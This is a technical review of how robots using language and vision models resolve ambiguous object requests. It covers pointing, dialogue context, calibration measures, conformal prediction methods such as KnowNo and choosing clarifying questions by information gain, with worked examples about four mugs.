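People often point when they say "this" or "that", and the gesture can show which object they mean when their words don't. Suppose the user points toward the counter, and this gesture is four times as likely if the target is on the counter as if it is on the shelf. The gesture alone raises the probability that the user means the white mug on the counter from 0.40 to 0.57, and so does the word "white" alone. Together they raise it to 0.84, just above the 0.83 at which the robot should act without asking.

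*MIGU* (Lu, Xiao and Hsu, 2026) found a similar effect in 100 real scenes. The system has GPT-5.6 Sol list the objects or places that fit the person's words and give a confidence for each. It also scores how closely the direction of the person's finger matches the direction to each candidate, allowing for errors in how people judge direction and distance, and multiplies the two scores. The combined score identified the target 83% of the time, compared with 51% for the gesture alone and 46% for the words alone.

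Lu and colleagues also ran eight tasks three times each on a mobile robot. Without asking questions, the robot planned for the right target in 20 of the 24 runs, and it did so in 22 when it could ask one yes-or-no question. In one task, the robot asked because two bottles still had probabilities of 0.54 and 0.41 after the system combined words and gesture.

Pointing is harder to use when the objects are spread around a home and the user may be behind the robot. In *Take That for Me*, Oyama, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) studied this with a robot that had mapped 114 objects in a mock home. If the user is out of view, the robot turns toward the sound of their voice. It multiplies three probabilities for each object. The first reflects how well the object matches the user's request. The second depends on which Japanese word for "this" or "that" the user chose, since the language has separate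 forms for things near the speaker, near the listener and far from both. The third depends on the angle between the object and a line from the user's eye through the wrist. GPT-4o receives the five most likely objects and either picks one or asks a single question. If it still can't pick one after the answer, the system takes the most likely object.

The robot found the right object in 48 of 90 trials. It did better with requests like "bring me that stuffed pig" (19 of 30) than with a bare "bring me that" (11 of 30). Without its question, it was right 36% of the time, compared with 42% for an older system that also used pointing but never asked. Even without the question, the target was among its top five of 114 objects in 71% of trials, so the cues narrowed the options far more reliably than they identified the target. GPT-4o wasted some of its questions by repeatedly asking what the object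 was used for.

People who stood in the robot's place found the right object 86% of the time without asking. Oyama and colleagues suggest that these participants may have followed the speaker's gaze, which the robot did not use. That is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of gaze from the effect of people's better understanding of the room.

VLAs can also take gestures as input. *DeicticVLA* (2026) trains one that accepts words, a gesture or both. The user makes the gesture by clicking on the object, which is less error-prone than pointing an arm across a room.

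### What the user said and usually does

Earlier conversation can show what "it" or "the heated one" means, if the planner finds the relevant sentence. In *REI-Bench*, Jiang and colleagues tested this with household tasks that a planner using the small language model LLaMA 3.1 8B had completed when the instructions were clear. They had GPT-4o-mini write a conversation to go before each instruction, then replaced names like "potato" with vaguer phrases. The 2,700 examples cover three degrees of vagueness and three kinds of conversation: complete ones, ones with misleading names such as "Mrs. Rose", and ones that also omit some information.

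Vague references lowered the success rate by 7.4 to 36.9 percentage points, depending on the planner. The LLaMA planner missed the right object in 22.6% of tasks when the references were explicit and in 53.9% when nearly all were vague. Having the model rewrite the request in clear terms before planning reduced the second figure to 40.1%. When the planner didn't see the conversation, it missed the object in 85.1% of tasks. The conversation therefore often contained the answer, but the planner often failed to use it. Jiang and colleagues tested mostly small models because they wanted ones that could run on a robot, so larger models may do better. Even then, conversation may help little when several objects of the same class are in view, as Cecchinato and colleagues found on JAG-D.

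A robot that remembers the user's habits may not need the user to mention the object. In a demonstration for *MEMORA* (2026), a robot has to prepare a drink using a memory built from video of a person's earlier actions, and it should choose that person's orange plastic cup over cups of other colors. A robot can also use habits to decide where to look. *Enhancing Object Search in Indoor Spaces via Personalized Object-factored Ontologies* (2025) gives the example of a user who spends more time in the living room than in the study, so the robot should expect to find a cup on the living room table.

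*EgoAsk* (2026) has a robot identify what it would need to know for future tasks and learn about household objects in advance, including a set of six different cups. A user could explain at a convenient time which cup belongs to whom, and the robot would then need to ask fewer questions when someone wants coffee.

### Searching without a map

A home robot can learn where the mugs are, but a robot in an unfamiliar building may not know what objects are there. *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (Ravichandran, Diller and colleagues, 2026) presents CLUE, a system for such places. It is unrelated to the attention-based ambiguity detector of the same name.

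In one task, a four-legged robot had to find the barrel with hazardous contents. As the robot moves, it builds a 3D map that it can search with words. A search for "barrel" returns the places that resemble one, and the robot plans a short route past them. If a search for "red backpack" finds nothing, the robot can try "backpack" and then "bag". GPT-5.1 keeps a record of what the robot has confirmed, what it has ruled out and what is uncertain, and uses it to choose the next action. In the barrel task, one of the three candidates wasn't a barrel and tarps covered the other two. The robot removed the tarps and read the signs underneath.

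CLUE attempted 15 tasks once each and succeeded in 13. A version with step-by-step instructions succeeded in 14. A planner that relied on its first map search succeeded in only three, and it usually failed because it went to the wrong object and stopped there. Checking took time, though, and CLUE averaged 223 seconds per task, compared with 175 for the version with instructions.

A ten-second question could save the robot nearly four minutes, but only if the user knows the answer, and the person who wants the hazardous barrel found may not know which one it is. CLUE cannot ask the user anything during a task. Ravichandran and colleagues assume that the robot can see everything it needs once it looks in the right place. Given the request "I need something to carry my robot outside", CLUE suggested a packing box, although the right answer was a cart. A short question about the robot's size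 might have prevented this mistake.

The system that Xu, Lan and colleagues built for requests like "I'm thirsty" also infers an object from its purpose and then searches for it. Its plans succeeded 83% of the time on one set of images and 88% on another. When the required object wasn't detectable in the image, the rates were 64% and 65%. Three evaluators judged the results, so the test shows that the system can find a suitable cup, but not that it can find the cup a particular user has in mind. Some errors came from GPT-5 hallucinations. Interaction with a person corrected about 40% of the failures.

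### How context makes a robot confidently wrong

Suppose the robot has learned that the user almost always wants the white mug on the counter. It gives that mug a probability of 0.95, the white mug on the shelf 0.03, and the other two 0.01 each. Today the user says "the mug" and points at the shelf. If the user is four times as likely to point there when they want a mug on the shelf, the white mug on the counter still has a probability of 0.85, so the robot fetches it without asking, despite the gesture.

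The arithmetic is correct, but the 0.95 describes the user's past requests and may not apply today. The user might have a guest or be using the mug to water a plant. If the user accepts the wrong mug because complaining is too much trouble, the robot may also count this as further evidence for the habit. Because it no longer asks, it has fewer chances to learn that the habit has changed.

*CarryOn* (2026) tests whether a robot can keep up with such changes. Its system stores preferences across conversations. When users revised their preferences, it followed the new ones in 20 of 24 subtasks. It also keeps a separate profile for each user, which matters when two people in a household mean different mugs by "my mug".

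A model's general knowledge can have the same effect as a habit. A robot might bring a child the brightest mug or a woman the red one because such pairings are common in the model's training data. These experiments didn't measure such stereotypes. The closest evidence is that some robot policies, when told to pick up one object, mostly picked up a different one that was usually associated with the scene. Lu and colleagues also give an example of a VLM assigning biased confidences to candidates. Their system doesn't calibrate these confidences, and they assume that the bias won't be strong enough to override the pointing.

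Even a relevant conversation can mislead the robot. In one *REI-Bench* task, the user had talked about making sandwiches with bread, cabbage and perhaps apple, then asked the robot to chill "the outer layer of the sandwich". The planner correctly picked up the bread, but then put it down and turned to the lettuce. When the instruction named the object clearly, the LLaMA planner missed it more often with the conversation (22.6%) than without it (17.2%).

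### What looking can't settle

Whether an observation helps depends on how it relates to what the user wants. For two mugs $i$ and $j$ and a new observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{p(i \mid o)}{p(j \mid o)} = \frac{p(i)}{p(j)} \cdot \frac{p(o \mid i)}{p(o \mid j)}$$

The last fraction compares how likely the robot would be to see $o$ if the user wanted mug $i$ and if the user wanted mug $j$. A close-up of the shelf normally looks the same whichever mug the user wants, so the fraction is 1. The robot could photograph all four mugs from every side and the probabilities would still be 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. If the user has asked for the mug with their name on it, the same photographs could show which mug they meant, because the request mentions a visible feature. An image of the user can also help, since people tend to point at what they want.

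A robot can't find some missing facts by looking at the room, because they concern past events. *OntoPlan* (2026) includes a request to return coffee cups to where they were before the guests came, and another about an appliance that broke during yesterday's cooking. In both cases, the robot reached the goal when the user answered its question but not when it received a fixed automatic reply. A robot that had been in the kitchen at the time might have remembered the answer.

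Even a robot with a perfect memory would still be unsure what the user wants now if the user's words, gestures and past behavior don't reveal it. People have the same problem. In Oyama and colleagues' experiment, when the speaker pointed and said only "bring me that", people chose the right object in 20 of 30 trials. After they were allowed to ask, they got 28 right.

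## Can the agent tell how likely it is to have the right object?

Under the cost rule, a robot should fetch a mug without asking once its probability of being right passes a threshold, such as 0.83. The kitchen example provides the probabilities, but a real robot has to estimate them from its models' outputs. When a model gives an object a score of 0.90, it isn't necessarily right 90% of the time.

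### Where the numbers come from

An object detector attaches a score to each box it returns. If the four mugs score 0.92, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.85 for "the mug", each score measures how well that box fits the words, and the scores don't add up to 1. Dividing each score by the total gives every mug a probability of about a quarter, but this calculation leaves out anything the robot knows about the user.

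A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that it might write next. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a written plan gives a probability for the whole plan, but the result depends heavily on the plan's length. Ren and colleagues avoid this by labelling the possible plans with letters and having the model choose a letter, which is a single token.

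Some commercial models don't provide token probabilities. A robot can instead send the model the same request 20 times and count how often it picks each mug. This measures how consistent the model is, which can be very different from how accurate it is. A model that always picks the most likely mug would pick it 20 times out of 20, even if the user wanted that mug only 40% of the time.

The robot can also run several models and count how many choose the same object, or ask one model how confident it is. Naveen, Liu and colleagues note in *Language as a Sensor* (2026) that such self-assessments are consistently miscalibrated and tend to be overconfident.

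### Comparing confidence with results

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. To measure it, researchers sort a model's choices into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share it got right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

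Suppose a robot makes 100 choices. It has a confidence of 0.90 in 50 of them and gets 35 right, and a confidence of 0.60 in the other 50 and gets 30 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0, so the calibration error is their average, 0.10. All of the error is in the first group, where it does the most harm because 0.90 is above the threshold of 0.83 and the robot acts without asking. In that group it loses an average of 18 seconds per choice to wrong mugs, when a question would have taken 10.

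A low calibration error isn't enough either. If the same robot, which gets 65 out of 100 choices right, gave every choice a confidence of 0.65, its calibration error would be zero, but it couldn't tell which requests need a question. Researchers therefore also measure how well a score separates good cases from bad ones. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

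### Doubtful regions and dissenting models

Nautiyal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, added an uncertainty estimate to CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. Their system divides the image into 196 patches and estimates the evidence for ($e^+$) and against ($e^-$) each patch being part of the described object. From these it computes a relevance score $\mu$ and a measure of missing evidence $u$, called vacuity:

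$$\mu = \frac{1+e^+}{2+e^++e^-}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{2+e^++e^-}$$

A patch with no evidence has a relevance of 0.5 and a vacuity of 1. A patch with 9 units of evidence on each side also has a relevance of 0.5, but its vacuity is 0.1. The system can therefore distinguish a lack of evidence from conflicting evidence.

The system calculates the uncertainty of an answer by averaging the vacuity of the patches with a relevance above 0.5. In a test on photographs of people, the predicted regions overlapped the true ones by about 62% on average. When the system rejected the most uncertain half of its answers, the average overlap for the rest was about 75%. However, a robot that asked about every rejected answer would ask about half of all requests. The overlap measure is also generous, because it assumes that the size of the true region is known.

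PROVE can also report that an object is missing, when no patch has much evidence in either direction. On two test sets, it rejected about two-thirds of requests for absent objects, while keeping 93% of requests for objects that were there on one set and 87% on the other.

For "the mug", an ideal version of this system would mark all four mugs with strong evidence and correctly report low uncertainty, because its uncertainty is about whether a region fits the words. A robot would have to notice separately that the marked area has four parts.

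A model can also be confident and wrong about a clear description. Sato, Sanda and colleagues (2026), in *FORUM*, tested this with 1,142 descriptions, each fitting one object in an image with at least two others of the same kind. Many include a negation, such as a car whose color is not silver. They compared the boxes from three models of different families. For one of them, Qwen3.5-27B, they also drew eight extra answers per image and treated the model as confident if at least seven agreed. The table shows how often its box was right, with the number of cases in brackets.

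| Qwen3.5-27B | Another model agrees | No other model agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 85.0% (579) | 33.3% (39) |
| Not confident | 55.8% (360) | 29.3% (92) |

When Qwen was confident but no other model chose the same region, it was right only a third of the time, so disagreement is a useful warning. However, these figures imply that Qwen was confident and wrong about 113 times, and this warning appeared in only 26 of those cases. In the other 87, at least one other model chose the same wrong region. Errors correlated at 0.47 between model families and 0.63 within a family, so a second model from the same family would catch even fewer of them.

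FORUM uses the agreement among its three models to choose a box as well as to judge it. It keeps the box that the most models agree on. This method found the right object in 69.1% of cases, compared with 64.7% for the best single model.

Every description in this test has one correct answer. If there are several mugs and three models all return the white one on the counter for "the mug", they may share a bias toward large or central objects. Their agreement would then be no evidence about which mug the user wants.

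### Overconfidence when the words are vague

Naveen and colleagues studied a robot that hears "I left my backpack on the table" before it has seen the backpack. Their model turns the sentence into a probability distribution over positions in the home, with a peak for each table. A peak's weight reflects how likely the speaker is to mean that table, and its spread reflects where on the table the backpack might be. The robot then updates this distribution with what its camera sees.

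They measured calibration with a quantity called ANEES, which compares the squared error with the predicted spread. With $x_n$ for the true position, $\mu_n$ for the predicted one and $\Sigma_n$ for the predicted covariance, it is

$$\text{ANEES} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} (x_n-\mu_n)^\top \Sigma_n^{-1} (x_n-\mu_n)$$

In three dimensions the ideal value is 3, and higher values mean overconfidence. If the errors are twice as large as predicted in every direction, the value is 12.

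Given the correct table, the trained model scored 1.8 in familiar scenes and 3.4 in new ones. A general language model estimating the same positions and spreads scored 72 and 172. Widening its predictions by a factor fitted on separate data lowered its scores to about 4 in familiar scenes and between 8 and 10 in new ones.

With more possible tables, the language models became more overconfident, while the trained model's median never rose above 4. The fitted correction now overcorrected, giving values between 0.1 and 0.6, which indicate heavy underconfidence. A correction that works for clear sentences may therefore fail on ambiguous ones, which are the ones a robot may need to ask about.

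Naveen and colleagues conclude that a robot is better off ignoring the sentence than using an overconfident reading of it. Their main measure supports this in the 44 runs where the camera eventually saw the object, but it is logarithmic, so it penalizes confident mistakes severely. Ignoring the sentence did worse on another of their measures, which counts how often the robot ended with less probability on the true location than a uniform guess would give it. This happened in 79.5% of the runs when the robot ignored the sentence, compared with 38.6% to 52.3% for the overconfident language models and 4.5% for the trained model. So the overconfident readings helped fairly often, but their failures were worse.

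### Keeping every option that might be right

A confidence score still needs a cut-off, and one chosen by hand may not suit a badly calibrated model. Conformal prediction computes the cut-off from examples with known answers. The options it keeps are called a prediction set. Ren and colleagues were the first to use the method for robots that plan with a language model. Their 2023 system, KnowNo, uses it to meet a success rate chosen by the user, and that rate holds even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated.

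KnowNo's planner receives a text containing the instruction, a list of the objects in view and some examples from other scenes. It writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the system adds E, "an option not listed here". The planner then chooses a letter. The probabilities it assigns to the five letters, rescaled to add up to 1, serve as its confidence $f(x)_y$ in each option $y$ for the situation $x$.

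Calibration requires $N$ situations in which someone has marked the right option $y_i$. Each gets a nonconformity score, which is high when the planner gave the right option little probability:

$$\kappa_i = 1 - f(x_i)_{y_i}$$

The designer chooses an acceptable failure rate $\epsilon$. The system sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$ as $\hat q$. In a new situation, it keeps every option with enough confidence:

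$$C(x) = \{\, y : f(x)_y \ge 1-\hat q \,\}$$

If the set has exactly one member, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the user to choose.

With 400 examples and a failure rate of 0.15, $\hat q$ is the 341st-lowest score. If the new situation comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 401 ranks. So with a probability of 341/401, or just over 85%, it is among the lowest 341 and the set contains the right option. This argument doesn't depend on how good the planner is. But a poor planner gives right options low confidence, which lowers the cut-off, lengthens the lists and leads to more questions.

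The 85% is an average over possible calibration sets, and a robot normally uses only one. With 400 examples, about one calibration set in a hundred would give a rate below roughly 81%. Ren and colleagues therefore make the cut-off stricter, so that the target holds for 99% of calibration sets. For tasks with several steps, they calibrate on whole sequences and score each one by the lowest confidence the planner gave to a right option at any step. Treating the steps as separate examples would invalidate the argument, because each action changes what the robot sees next.

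Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo in simulation, where a robot arm moved blocks and bowls according to instructions that were vague about objects, numbers or positions. Of the methods they compared, KnowNo came closest overall to the 85% target. For the same success rate, it needed up to 24% less help than Simple Set, which adds options until their combined raw confidence reaches the target. The difference was larger on more ambiguous tasks.

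They also ran two tests with real robots. In the first, an arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences. In the second, a mobile robot worked in an office kitchen. They tuned Simple Set to plan as accurately as KnowNo so that the two could be compared by how many questions they asked. All figures are percentages.

| Task and method | Right plan | Task completed | Steps with a question |
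|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting, KnowNo (target 75) | 76 | 74 | 58 |
| Food sorting, Simple Set | 76 | 72 | 72 |
| Food sorting, never asks | 41 | 38 | 0 |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85) | 87 | 76 | 67 |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87 | 75 | 81 |
| Kitchen, never asks | 62 | 51 | 0 |

Ren and colleagues summarize the reduction in help as 10–24%. In both of these tests, it was 14 percentage points when counted by step. The reduction was only 8 points when counted by whole food-sorting trials, because KnowNo still asked at least once in 92% of them. In the kitchen, 87% of the robot's plans were right, but it completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee covers the plan but not physical errors, such as the arm dropping an object.

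### An average that hides the kitchen

Suppose calibration gives a $\hat q$ of 0.75, so the cut-off is 0.25, and the planner's confidences match the true probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The prediction set contains only the two white mugs, so the robot asks which of them the user wants. But 30% of the time the user wants the red or the blue mug, so in this scene the set includes the right mug only 70% of the time, below the 85% target.

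The guarantee still holds, because it is an average over all the situations the robot meets. If half of its requests are like this one and it gets all the others right, its overall rate is exactly 85%. A guarantee for each scene would be more useful, but *Conformal Coverage Guarantees for Any Video Temporal Grounder* (2026) notes that an exact one is impossible without assumptions about the distribution of the data.

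*Conformal Prediction and MLLM aided Uncertainty Quantification in Scene Graph Generation* (2025) gives a separate guarantee for each class of object. A robot could likewise calibrate separately for requests that fit several objects, or for medicine requests. Each group then needs its own examples, and a strict target needs many of them. The formula works only if the position it gives is no higher than $N$, so the 99.8% threshold for medicine would need at least 499 labelled medicine requests. With fewer, the robot would have to keep every option.

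Another approach is to adapt the nonconformity score to the situation. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* that fixed scores are often too cautious in easy cases and unsafe in hard ones. They trained a small network to set a robot's safety margin around obstacles. In simulation, the robot reached its goal 91.5% of the time, compared with 87.8% with standard conformal prediction, and took shorter detours. They did not test the method on instructions, and the guarantee still holds only on average.

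If the list leaves out the right mug, the user can at least see the mistake. KnowNo assumes that the user then stops the robot, though a real user would probably just say "the red one". A list containing only one wrong mug is worse, because the robot fetches that mug without asking. If one mug had a probability of 0.28 and the other three had 0.24 each, only the first would pass the cut-off of 0.25, and the robot would be wrong 72% of the time. This can happen because the robot compares each option with the cut-off separately, without considering the total probability of the rejected options. A designer could prevent this by also applying the cost threshold, so that the robot acts only if one option is left and its probability is at least 0.83.

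### What else the guarantee assumes

The calibration examples have to resemble the situations the robot will meet. The formal condition is exchangeability, which *Data-Driven Calibration of Prediction Sets in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) defines as a joint distribution that stays the same when the data are reordered. Examples from an office kitchen don't satisfy it for a family home. Even within one home, the condition can fail if the user buys new mugs or starts phrasing requests differently. Ren and colleagues suggest collecting examples from the end user, who would say what each request meant. In their own work, labelling 400 examples took about 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and 4 hours for longer ones, which is a lot to ask of a home user.

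The right option also has to be available. Option E covers actions that the planner left out, since the user can supply the missing one. It helps less with objects that the detector missed, because Ren and colleagues assume that the text given to the planner describes the scene completely. If the detector misses the mug on the shelf, the planner may be very confident about a mug on the counter. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) applies the method to images, with prediction sets over the candidate objects in an image. *Seeing with Partial Certainty* (2025) does something similar for rooms, which it matches to a user's descriptions.

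Finally, the guarantee assumes that users answer correctly. In the photograph test by Terashima and colleagues, the answer to a question led to the right object at most 88.5% of the time. If a robot asks a question on 67% of its requests, as KnowNo did in the office kitchen, and one answer in ten goes wrong, its success rate falls by up to 7 percentage points. This drop won't show up in calibration unless the examples include real answers.

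### Explaining the options before choosing

KnowNo often asks even when the instruction is clear. Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, tried to reduce this by having the planner reason about the options first. They started with 400 tasks for which people had marked all the valid options, and had a language model explain why those options were valid. For a new task, the planner gets the three most similar examples with their explanations, writes its own explanation and then chooses. It can choose by conformal prediction or just list the options it considers valid, which Liang and colleagues call direct prediction.

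They tested this with GPT-4 Turbo on 200 household tasks, some with safety risks. The table gives percentages, and the target for the conformal methods was 85%.

| Method | Success | Asked | Asked when task was clear | Wrong when acting without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5 | 77.5 | 51.3 | 35.3 |
| Introspective, conformal | 87.5 | 63.0 | 6.4 | 21.6 |
| Introspective, direct | 96.5 | 67.5 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
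| Simple prompt, direct | 82.5 | 63.0 | 3.8 | 36.2 |

The explanations reduced over-asking from 51.3% to 6.4% and slightly raised the success rate. KnowNo's overall success rate was almost exactly on target, but it acted without asking on 45 of the 200 tasks and was wrong on about 16 of those. Its guarantee also sets no limit on errors among the tasks where the robot doesn't ask, and the user has no chance to prevent those errors.

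Direct prediction did better than conformal prediction on almost every measure. Even the simple prompt, without explanations, rarely over-asked. This suggests that GPT-4 Turbo could often list the right options, and that its letter probabilities were a poor guide to them. But direct prediction has no guarantee, and the designer can't make it stricter for medicine. *Introspective Planning* also draws its test tasks and its 400 examples from similar material, so the advantage might be smaller in an unfamiliar home.

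*CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the planner with conformal prediction in mind. If training can raise the planner's confidence in the right options, the planner can meet the same guarantee with shorter lists and fewer questions.

### Scattered answers and paired instructions

Robots can also estimate their uncertainty from how much a language model's answers to the same command differ. In *CLARA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2023), the model responds to each command 15 times, with different examples in the prompt and the objects listed in a different order each time. The system converts the objects named in the answers into vectors and averages the distances between them. In one example, three answers to "pick a block" name a yellow, a red and a blue block. The average distance is about 2.1, so the command counts as uncertain. For uncertain commands, the model then judges whether the robot can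 do the task. If it can, the system treats the command as ambiguous and asks a question. If not, it treats the command as infeasible.

With the language model InstructGPT, the distances separated clear commands from the rest with an AUROC of 0.870. A standard measure based on token probabilities reached 0.867, so the main benefit of sampling is that it works without those probabilities. The method correctly sorted commands into clear, ambiguous and infeasible 71.0% of the time, compared with 53.2% for the better of two alternatives.

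The threshold is the 80th percentile of the distances for clear commands, so the system treats about one clear command in five as uncertain. It could also miss the ambiguity in the kitchen, because if the object list calls both white mugs "white mug", answers that mean different mugs are identical and the distance is zero. When a robot needs an object it hasn't seen yet, the system wrongly treats the command as ambiguous and asks the user, although the robot could have looked around.

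*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) compares several of these methods on a text-only benchmark of 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions. In one pair, the kitchen has a ceramic mug and a glass one. The clear instruction is to pour coffee into "a ceramic mug", and the ambiguous one is to pour it into "a mug". *AmbiK* tests KnowNo, two other conformal methods and a simple prompt in which the model labels its own plan "certain" or "uncertain", using language models from 2023 and 2024.

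Most combinations of method and model either almost always asked or almost never did. KnowNo with GPT-4 produced a longer list for the ambiguous version in only 16% of the pairs. The best result was 44%, for a conformal method based on repeated sampling with Llama 3 8B. (The text of *AmbiK* says every other method scored below 10%, but its table contradicts this.) The simple prompt produced more accurate lists than the conformal methods in most cases. Ivanova and colleagues conclude that token probabilities are probably a poor measure of uncertainty, because the models put nearly all the probability on their first choice.

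Their success scores are harder to interpret. A planner that always acts on its first choice scored zero on every type of task, even the clear ones and even with GPT-4. GPT-4 can surely plan some clear kitchen tasks, so the scoring, which looks for certain keywords in the plan, probably missed correct answers. The comparison within pairs doesn't depend on those keywords and is more convincing. When Ivanova and colleagues ran KnowNo on its original data with GPT-3.5, it succeeded 79% of the time and asked 80% of the time, which they consider consistent with the original results. So KnowNo's results seem reproducible on simple one-step tasks but don't carry over to more complex ones.

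### Is the instruction unclear, or just the model?

Ding and colleagues object that confidence describes the model, not the instruction. The same objection applies to prediction sets. If a user in a kitchen with several mugs says "the mug", a planner that strongly favors objects on counters may give the white mug on the counter a confidence of 0.95. The prediction set then contains only that mug, so the robot doesn't ask. If the user later says "the red mug" in dim light and the robot can't tell the red mug from the blue one, the set contains both, and the robot asks a question that the user has already answered.

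Conformal prediction can still reach its target success rate despite both mistakes, because it only controls how often the list contains the right option across all requests. The objection therefore applies only to the choice of when to ask, and the evidence supports it there. In the test by Liang and colleagues, KnowNo reached its target but asked for clarification on about half of the clear tasks. On AmbiK, its lists for ambiguous instructions were mostly no longer than its lists for clear ones. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that their own method can't tell different types of uncertainty apart, and warn that this could make it unsafe in critical systems.

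Some researchers calibrate on whether an instruction is ambiguous. *LLM-based ambiguity detection in natural language instructions for collaborative surgical robots* (2025) applies conformal prediction to the labels "ambiguous" and "non-ambiguous". Several language models score an instruction, and the system compares the scores with those of 40 requests that people have labelled. If the comparison doesn't single out one label, the system classes the instruction as uncertain, which can also lead to a question. Forty examples are very few for surgery. If half of them are ambiguous, the system cannot reject the label "ambiguous" at a significance level below about 5%.

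*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) keeps the list of options, but its nonconformity score penalizes the model for leaving out any suitable option, not just the one the user had in mind. For "the mug", the list should contain all four mugs, and the robot would ask about all of them instead of guessing that the user wants a white one. But if "suitable" means only that an object fits the words, the robot would ask even when the user is standing next to the white mug, holding a teapot.

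The objection overstates how much the source of the uncertainty matters when the robot is deciding whether to act. Fetching the wrong mug wastes 60 seconds whether the instruction was vague or the light was bad, so the robot needs a well-calibrated probability in either case. The source matters once the robot has decided not to act. The robot could separately estimate how many objects fit the instruction and how likely each is to be the target. When the user holds the teapot, four mugs fit but one has a probability of 0.95, so the robot should fetch it. When the user asks for the red mug in dim light, only one mug fits, but the robot might give the likelier of two mugs a probability of just 0.60. It should then move closer or turn on a light before asking.

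## Which question should the agent ask?

Once a robot has decided to ask which mug the user meant, it still has to choose a question. It could confirm its best guess ("Do you mean the white one on the counter?"), ask about an attribute ("What color is it?"), list all four mugs, or point at one and ask "This one?" The choice affects how many questions the robot needs and how likely the user is to give an answer it can use.

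### Bits and correct guesses

Researchers often compare questions by their information gain, the average amount by which the answer reduces the robot's uncertainty. The measure of uncertainty is the entropy $H$, calculated as for RoboFollow's scenes but over which mug is the target. If $p(v)$ is the probability of answer $v$ and $H_v$ the entropy that remains after that answer, then

$$\text{IG} = H - \sum_v p(v)\,H_v$$

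Entropy is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The four mugs, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, have an entropy of 1.85 bits.

If the user always answers correctly, a question's information gain equals the entropy of its answer. "Is it on the counter?" gets a "yes" with probability 0.60 and a "no" with probability 0.40, so it yields 0.97 bits. "What color is it?" gets "white", "red" or "blue" with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, so it yields 1.16 bits.

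A more practical measure is how often the robot would be right if it fetched the most likely mug after hearing the answer. After "Is it on the counter?", it would fetch the white mug on the counter if the answer was yes and the other white mug if it was no, and be right with probability 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70. After "What color is it?", it would fetch the white mug on the counter, the red mug or the blue mug, depending on the answer, and be right with probability 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.70.

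| Question | Information gain | Best guess right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 40% |
| "Is it white?" | 0.88 bits | 60% |
| "Is it on the counter?" | 0.97 bits | 70% |
| "Do you mean the white one on the counter?" | 0.97 bits | 70% |
| "What color is it?" | 1.16 bits | 70% |
| A list of all four mugs | 1.85 bits | 100% |

The two measures differ because information gain counts everything the answer rules out, while the success rate depends only on the likeliest mug that remains. The color question sometimes identifies the red or blue mug, but 70% of the time it leaves two white mugs with similar probabilities. The location question always leaves two mugs, but one is at least twice as likely as the other. If the robot can ask only once, the two questions are equally good.

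The extra information from the color question is useful if the robot can ask again. Suppose each question takes 10 seconds and the robot keeps asking until it is certain. Asking about location and then color always takes 20 seconds. Asking about color first takes 17 seconds on average, because the robot needs a second question only if the answer is "white".

But the question with the highest information gain isn't always the best first question. If the robot first confirms the white mug on the counter, it needs no further questions 40% of the time. If the answer is "no", asking about color identifies the right mug, because the other three all have different colors. This order takes 16 seconds on average. A robot that chooses questions by information gain misses this order because it looks only one question ahead.

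A full list is better still if the robot can read it out and get an answer in less than 16 seconds, which seems realistic for four mugs. With a dozen mugs, the list would take longer and the user would have to remember it, so the robot should probably start with an attribute question. A list also makes sense when each interruption is especially disruptive, such as when the user is on the phone.

Pointing at a mug and asking "This one?" provides as much information as describing the mug and asking the user to confirm it. Pointing works even if the robot has no good description of the mug, but the user has to be able to see the arm.

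### Robots that ask before they grasp

Robotics researchers have used information gain since at least 2013, when Deits and colleagues applied it to spoken manipulation commands in *Clarifying Commands with Information-Theoretic Human-Robot Dialog*. Their method chose the question that would most reduce the entropy over what the command referred to. According to Terashima and colleagues, uncertainty fell with each turn of the dialogue. The question always came right after the command, regardless of whether that was a good time to ask.

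A robot's question can be ambiguous too. "Do you mean the white mug?" is a poor question when there are two white mugs, because a "yes" leaves both. Tellex, Knepper and colleagues (2014) worked on this problem in *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics*, although their robots weren't asking what a user meant. The robots were assembling an IKEA table and needed a person to hand them parts or turn something over. In simplified form, the system scored a sentence $s$ for an intended action $a$ by how well the two fit, compared with all the actions the listener might consider:

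$$\text{score}(s) = \frac{\text{fit}(s, a)}{\sum_{a'} \text{fit}(s, a')}$$

A request for "the white mug" would score about one half in the kitchen, and "the white mug on the shelf" would score close to 1. A system that considers only the numerator tends to prefer the shorter, ambiguous phrase.

In an online test, people picked the action the robot wanted 64% of the time with this score and 52% of the time with the numerator alone. "Help me" did no better than chance, at 21%, while requests written by the researchers reached 94%. In a study with 16 people and real robots, 77.6% of interventions were error-free with the full score, compared with 57.1% with "Please help me". The system didn't update any belief from what people said. Some participants asked clarifying questions, which the robots couldn't answer.

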